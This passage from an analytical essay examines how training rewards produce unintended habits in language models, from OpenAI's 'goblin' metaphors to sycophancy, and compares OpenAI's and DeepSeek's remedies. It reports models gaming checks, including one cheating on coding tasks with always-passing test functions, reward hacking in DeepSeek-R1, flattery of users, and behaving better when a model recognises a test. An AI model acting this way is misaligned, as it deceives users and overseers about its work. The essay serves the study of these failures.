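OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. It then tracked creature words during training, with and without that prompt, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases.

The same relative rise can add very different numbers of goblin mentions. If mentions rose from 1 to 3 per 100 responses with the Nerdy personality, they would rise from 1 to 3 per 7,800 in other responses, where the rate is one seventy-eighth as high. The Nerdy personality would still account for two-thirds of all mentions. Training would produce this pattern if it raised the log-odds of the word "goblin" by the same amount under every prompt, which is plausible because the same parameters produce the model's answers in every setting.

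However, another reward that applied without the Nerdy prompt could have favoured creature words in the same training run. Retraining the model without the Nerdy reward would show whether that reward was responsible. OpenAI reports no such run and says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how far a habit of mentioning goblins spreads beyond the system prompt used in training. They fine-tuned open models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on answers that all mentioned goblins, and varied only the system prompt. When they trained the larger model under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 60% of its answers under that prompt and in 51% under other prompts.

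Training under the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt, by contrast, left the habit mostly confined to that prompt, where its rate was 62 percentage points higher than the average under others. This seems to count against OpenAI's account, since a distinctive prompt was enough to contain the habit.

But the habit spread when the researchers first trained the model on goblins with no system prompt. After that first stage, the model mentioned goblins in 46% of its answers outside the prompts used in the next stage. Further training under those prompts raised the figure to 68%. Without the first stage, the same training had left the figure at 0.4%. So training under a special prompt may spread a habit mainly when the model already shows it by default. ChatGPT may well have already had the habit, as Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports that some users had noticed creatures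 in its answers for at least a year.

These experiments used example answers, whereas the Nerdy reward acted through reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues also ran a reinforcement learning experiment, in which a model could cheat on coding problems by writing a test function that always passed. Nobody had first trained the model to cheat by default. After training under a prompt that described an expert programmer, it cheated in 50% of its answers under that prompt and 54% under one that told it not to cheat.

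The researchers suggest that a habit spreads further when the training prompt puts the model in a state close to its default. They measured closeness by comparing the model's activations under each prompt with those under no system prompt. Across 120 fine-tuned models, habits learned under more distant prompts tended to stay more confined, with an average correlation of 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.59 for the larger. A programmer prompt may be closer to the default than a nerdy mentor prompt.

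### The loop through fine-tuning data

OpenAI describes a second way for the habit to spread. Developers often save responses that a model writes during reinforcement learning and use them as examples for fine-tuning. If the reward has made goblin metaphors more common, more of the saved responses contain them. The next model learns to copy those responses, so it already uses the metaphors more often when its own reinforcement learning starts.

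Once goblin metaphors are in the fine-tuning examples, the model can keep using them without the reward. They can also spread beyond the Nerdy personality if the responses are saved without the Nerdy prompt, because fine-tuning then teaches the model to write that way for all users. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the prompts.

A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit. But the company doesn't give the proportion of examples affected or compare GPT-5.5 with a copy trained on cleaned data, so nobody outside can tell how much the loop contributed.

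### The remedy, and why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. Because the prompt that most encouraged goblins was no longer in use, the drop doesn't show that the model had unlearned the habit. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out data containing creature words. Such a filter can also discard good examples, since most uses of "frog" in the data turned out to be legitimate.

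These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality after launch, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 trained on the Nerdy reward as well or only on the affected examples, so their effects can't be separated.

When employees noticed the goblins in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt telling the model to avoid mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Gizmodo notes that the instruction appeared twice. The instruction suppresses the habit in Codex but does not change the model's parameters. Arena, a site where people compare models, used no such instruction and said it saw the trend in its own traffic,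 according to the blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*.

Zhao and colleagues propose preventing the spread during training. While the model learns the new behaviour under a special system prompt, they add a KL penalty on its answers without a system prompt. This limits change where the developer doesn't want it, whereas the usual KL penalty limits change on the training prompts. When they trained the smaller model to mention goblins under the helpful-assistant prompt, the penalty cut mentions under other prompts from 39% to 4.5%, and mentions under the training prompt rose slightly.

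In the coding experiment, the penalty reduced cheating from 42–55%, depending on the prompt, to at most 0.2%, and the model kept most of its gain in accuracy. The usual penalty also eliminated cheating, but the model lost most of that gain. But both penalties keep the model close to its starting point, so neither would remove goblin metaphors it had already picked up from its fine-tuning data.

### How the case differs from sycophancy

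OpenAI says that its changes to GPT-4o weakened a primary reward signal, but it doesn't say this of the Nerdy reward, and there may have been no signal against the goblin metaphors to weaken. Advice on cleaning an oven is equally accurate and safe whether or not it calls the oven a goblin, so rewards for accuracy and safety would score both versions about the same. Even a small bias in the Nerdy reward could then determine which version training favoured, and giving accuracy more weight would not have prevented this.

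The goblin metaphors also differ in that they become a fault only when readers meet them in answer after answer. A single "little goblin", as OpenAI says, "could be harmless, even charming", whereas praising someone for giving up medication is bad advice even if the chatbot does it only once. A reward that scores each response separately can't detect repetition across answers, so a developer has to count the word across many responses.

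In both cases, a reward with a reasonable purpose appears to have favoured something that tends to occur alongside the intended result. Flattery tends to accompany user satisfaction and creature metaphors tend to accompany playfulness, much as goodbyes accompanied hearts in Meta's experiment. The evidence is better for the goblins, because OpenAI measured how much the reward favoured the creature words but has published no such measurement for the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal in GPT-4o.

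### Using the audit before a release

A developer could run the same comparison on every reward before launching a model. To check for sycophancy, the developer would measure the average gap between flattering and candid responses under each reward, multiply it by that reward's weight and add up the results. The total would show how much of the primary signal's restraint was left. (If the algorithm rescales each reward, the developer has to rescale the gaps too.)

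The audit works only on tasks where some responses show the habit and others don't. It also measures rewards at only one stage of training, and a habit's effects can change later. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a model that learned to write its own software tools. In steps 3 to 5 of training, code with helper functions scored higher because it passed more tests. By step 6, the model was writing code so elaborate that the function name it declared no longer matched any function in the program. An audit at step 5 would have found higher scores for helper functions and no reason to object. The failure was hard to see in the total reward, but a separate count of mismatched names revealed it.

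Choosing what to look for is harder still. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* tried to reproduce the habit before OpenAI explained it, mostly by asking short questions about creatures or words beginning with G. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature starting with that letter. The paper took the results as evidence that training on human feedback was not the cause. But the habit OpenAI described was the use of metaphors, which a one-word answer has no room for.

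Mentions of goblins were easy to count once someone suspected a problem. The essay *the goblins are the paperclips* argues that people noticed this habit only because it came down to a single noun, and that other habits could be biases in formatting or in how often a model uses a tool. It speculates that behaviour rewarded in one setting spreads to others far more often than anyone notices. That is plausible, but the goblin case alone can't show how often it happens.

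Some traits may also barely show in the rewards. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models picked up a trait from the judge that scored their responses, through how it ranked them. The part of the reward that differed between judges carried the trait, and it made up only a few per cent of the variation in scores. Removing that part stopped the transfer in both settings where the researchers tried it, while training otherwise changed the model as much as before. Comparing paired outputs could reveal such a trait only if someone already suspected it and could tell which responses showed it.

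## Two developers' remedies

After April 2025, OpenAI knew to look for sycophancy. When it trained GPT-5, released that August, it scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a separate reward signal. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, instead trained its R1 model on a preference reward only near the end of training, to limit what the model could learn from the reward's mistakes.

### A reward aimed at sycophancy

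OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, describes the method in one sentence. OpenAI scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use, and used the scores as a reward. The card doesn't specify who or what assigned the scores, how much weight they had, or whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were still used as a reward.

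OpenAI then compared GPT-4o with gpt-5-main, which answers most questions in ChatGPT, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it answers.

| Model | Offline sycophancy score (lower is better) | Live prevalence compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | – |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 | −69% (free users), −75% (paid users) |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 | not given |

The offline test uses a fixed set of messages that resemble real ones and could draw out a bad response. The live figures, which OpenAI calls preliminary, come from a random sample of responses in early A/B tests. These are more informative because nobody chose the prompts to provoke flattery.

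Both results are hard to interpret in absolute terms. OpenAI doesn't say whether 0.145 is a share of responses or an average rating, and it gives no starting rate for the live figures. A 75% fall could be from 8% of responses to 2%, or from 0.8% to 0.2%. OpenAI also made the comparison with the most recent GPT-4o, not the version it withdrew in April, so the results don't show how the withdrawn version would have scored.

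### How much the reward contributed

GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides the new reward. For example, OpenAI found that the share of factual claims containing an error was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o on prompts like those ChatGPT receives. A better-informed model might correct more of its users' mistakes even without a reward for doing so. To isolate the reward's effect, OpenAI would have to train GPT-5 again without that reward, and the company reports no such experiment.

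However, gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests for threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, though OpenAI's reviewers judged the failures in the second category to be of low severity. Since the new model was not better at everything, the reward is a plausible cause of much of the fall in sycophancy, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much. The evidence for gpt-5-thinking is even weaker, because OpenAI compared its sycophancy only with GPT-4o's and not with that of o3, the reasoning model it replaced.

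Users' preferences also continued to influence ChatGPT through its new router, a program that decides which model answers each message. OpenAI kept training the router on signals that included how often users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. If users preferred the more flattering of two models for personal questions, the router could learn to choose it more often, even though both models had become less sycophantic. Testing each model separately wouldn't reveal whether this had happened.

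### Over-optimising the new score

As with the agreement penalty, training can favour sycophancy that the scorer misses. If OpenAI's tests used the same scoring method, they would miss it too.

Suppose that 10% of a model's responses are sycophantic and the scorer detects 60% of them, so the measured rate is 6%. If training cuts the detectable kind by 75% and leaves the rest unchanged, the measured rate falls by 75%, to 1.5%, but the true rate falls by only 45%, to 5.5%. OpenAI checked its automatic grader for factual errors against human judgements, and the two agreed 75% of the time. It reports no such check for the sycophancy score.

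The scorer could also misclassify warmth as flattery, and training would then make the model colder but no more candid. How much colder it could become depends partly on whether the score has a floor. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) subtracts a sycophancy score from the reward. The score comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations. It is positive for sycophantic answers and negative for others, so subtracting it gives a bonus to every answer with a negative score. The bonus grows as the score falls, so a model might earn more by contradicting users more harshly. If the score stopped at zero, it would give a harsh correction no advantage over a polite one.

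*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) needs no detector. It applies the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for getting honest answers from survey respondents when nobody can check them. Each response in a group answers the same question and predicts how the others will answer. One part of the reward favours answers that are more common than the group predicted, and the other favours accurate predictions. In theory, if the group is large enough, an honest answer receives more reward on average than a sycophantic one.

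In tests, this reward did about as well as training on the correct answers. But the benefit vanished when the researchers dropped the score for predictions, and that score reduced sycophancy even when used alone. They can't explain why or rule out a difference in the rewards' variance as the cause. The models had only 3 to 4 billion parameters, and every question had a fixed form of answer, so the method is still far from scoring open-ended feedback, such as comments on a business plan.

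### Complaints that GPT-5 was cold

Fortune (2025) reported that within days of the launch, ChatGPT users were complaining of a "cold" or "blunt" style. One user quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT users are still fuming about GPT-5's downgrades* called the model "creatively and emotionally flat".

The discontent had causes other than the new reward. OpenAI had removed the older models from ChatGPT without notice. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes people mourning models that had served as their therapists, friends and romantic partners, and developers complaining of worse performance. Someone used to GPT-4o's praise might also find an ordinary, friendly correction cold.

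OpenAI could test whether the reward itself made the model cold by writing pairs of responses that make the same correction, one warmly and one curtly, and running both through the sycophancy scorer. If the warm ones were scored as more sycophantic, training on the score would have discouraged warmth.

The day after the launch, Altman responded to the complaints by promising to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and to "watch usage to determine how long to support it", according to posts quoted by Willison. By 12 August it was available to all paying users by default. OpenAI had made its main model less sycophantic, but user demand led it to restore access to one that scored nearly three times as high on the company's own sycophancy test.

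On 15 August, OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". In the announcement, quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, the company promised touches such as "Good question" or "Great start" and said internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy". Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* pointed out that OpenAI did not explain how praising a user's input differs from sycophancy. On the company's developer forum, the person who started the thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* complained that "Great question!" had begun to appear in responses where it hadn't before.

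The claim that sycophancy did not rise depends on what the tests count. A scorer might reasonably ignore "Great question!" because it does little harm compared with endorsing a false belief, and adding the phrase to every response would then not change the sycophancy score. The more serious risk is that training for warmth also makes the model less willing to correct people, as other researchers had found in smaller experiments. An offline test built around users' false beliefs could detect that, but OpenAI did not describe its tests or publish their results.

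In November, OpenAI made GPT-5.1 Instant, by then ChatGPT's most-used model, warmer by default. Users soon found GPT-5.1 overfamiliar.

### Measurements in 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI again tried to reduce flattery by updating GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter, less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the model OpenAI had released in August.

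| OpenAI test | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of health answers | 3,361 characters | 2,970 characters |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The standard error of the new MentalHealthBench score is about 0.97. If the old score was equally uncertain, the drop is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance.

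OpenAI published no comparison of how much the two versions flatter users, so the figures show what the update may have made worse but not whether it reduced flattery. They also don't show that reducing flattery caused the errors, because the update made answers shorter too. A shorter health answer may leave out something the test gives credit for, even after an adjustment for length.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. It qualified this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses, which the name suggests are needlessly discouraging. Tracking these too is a good idea, because a discouraging model can look like a success if developers measure only sycophancy.

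Evidence from outside the companies is less reassuring. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, published on the Russian site TechInsider, Gubailovsky summarised a Stanford study of what had become of language models' known weaknesses. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them. Three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with the user.

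A journalist's informal test suggests that some sycophancy may remain. For TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'*, she tried five ways of getting ChatGPT to flatter or agree with her. It refused to accept that people use only 10% of their brains, even when she claimed to have researched the subject, and it advised her not to quit a secure job to build an app. But when she said that social media had made people happier, it agreed only in part, and when she said the opposite in a new conversation, it answered "Broadly, yes". After a short chat about her work, it judged her intelligence "clearly above average". Five prompts are weak evidence, and one of the two opinions about social media may have better support. Still, a test made up of factual questions would not have revealed the response about her intelligence.

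These results are not directly comparable. OpenAI's 2025 figures use its own prompts and an unexplained scale, Anthropic compares one Claude model with another, and the Stanford study covers the field over several years. A developer can truthfully report that its latest model is less sycophantic than the previous one while models in general score worse on older academic tests. Ranking the companies would require testing every model with the same prompts, definition of sycophancy and judge.

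Even a shared test might understate the problem if models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, reports that OpenAI found more signs of such recognition in that model than in its predecessor. Sampling real conversations, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, largely avoids this difficulty, but only the developer can do it.

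### DeepSeek's time limit

DeepSeek's remedy was to limit how long the model trained on learned rewards, which does not require detecting any particular habit. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the last stage of reinforcement learning for R1 ran for 1,700 steps. For the first 1,300, the model trained on mathematics, coding and logic problems, which a rule-based checker could mark, with a further reward for keeping its reasoning in one language. The team added general requests and rewards from learned models of helpfulness and safety only in the final 400 steps.

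The team trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses that DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, had compared. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the team kept only pairs with a clear winner. The team also balanced the lengths of the winning and losing responses so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long answers.

These precautions weren't enough. As training on the helpfulness reward continued, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. The researchers call this reward hacking and blame biases in the reward model. Their evidence is a single pair of curves, which doesn't show how the model earned the higher scores. The helpfulness reward came from requests that didn't involve hard reasoning, so the model may instead have become more helpful on those while losing some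 of its programming skill. To tell which explanation is right, the team would need people to judge the helpfulness of the later responses.

Limiting the number of steps restrains the reward's influence, which a smaller weight might not do. In R1's training, each general request belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and the matching reward model supplied most of its reward. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers to the same request, so a smaller weight on helpfulness would have largely cancelled out. The KL penalty would not have stopped a slow drift either, because it measures change from a reference model. In the previous stage, DeepSeek replaced that reference with the newest version of the model every 400 steps, and it kept most of that stage's settings for the last one.

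The earlier example, in which a primary signal and a conflicting user signal each have a weight of 1, roughly illustrates the effect a time limit can have. Suppose every training step adds equally to the exponent in the odds formula, and the primary signal applies throughout.

| Share of training that includes the user signal | Agreement after training |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The last 400 of 1,700 steps | 11% |
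| Half | 21% |
| All | 54% |

In this idealised case, a signal active for 24% of the steps has the same effect as one with 24% of the weight. Its bias still affects training, but the primary signal outweighs it. Real training is less regular, and a model may learn an easy trick in far fewer than 400 steps.

The 400 steps seem to have helped. Over the whole stage, R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, two benchmarks in which a language model judges responses to general requests. An earlier stage that trained only on reasoning had barely raised the AlpacaEval score and had lowered the ArenaHard one, so the preference reward probably accounts for most of the gain. R1's Codeforces rating also rose, from 1746 to 2029, which suggests the team stopped before the decline seen in the longer run did much harm.

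The gain on ArenaHard may overstate the improvement. DeepSeek-V3 compared the pairs for the helpfulness model using instructions that followed the format of those for ArenaHard's judge. Training therefore rewarded R1 for satisfying a judge much like the one that later graded it.

### Choosing between the remedies

OpenAI's remedy works only if the developer knows which fault to look for and can recognise it in a single response. DeepSeek's time limit requires neither, but the developer does have to know which signal is unreliable and have a trustworthy measure that shows when to stop. DeepSeek used Codeforces for this, but a contest score wouldn't reveal that a model had begun to praise bad business plans, so a developer worried about sycophancy would also need a test for it. DeepSeek doesn't explain why it chose 400 steps, and the right number would probably differ for another reward model.

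The two remedies also have different drawbacks. A time limit gives up any further improvement the preference reward could have brought, and developers may have to let a longer run go wrong to find the limit. For a sycophancy score, somebody has to build and check a scorer, and using the score may make the model less pleasant to use. OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o suggests that commercial pressure can then undo part of the benefit.

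Each remedy also leaves some failures untouched. The sycophancy score does not reduce goblins, early goodbyes or any other habit that nobody has thought to score. A short phase of preference training limits all such habits but removes none, and habits that the model picked up earlier, for instance from its fine-tuning examples, remain. Meta's moderate version produced many goodbyes, which shows that even limited exposure to preference training may be enough to cause such a habit.

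A developer could use both, by training briefly on user reactions and measuring sycophancy at intervals to decide when to stop. Also using the sycophancy score as a reward would reduce flattery directly but make the score less reliable as a test. The developer could then keep a second scorer, built by different people from different examples, out of training. A widening gap between the two scores would be an early sign that the model is exploiting the first scorer.
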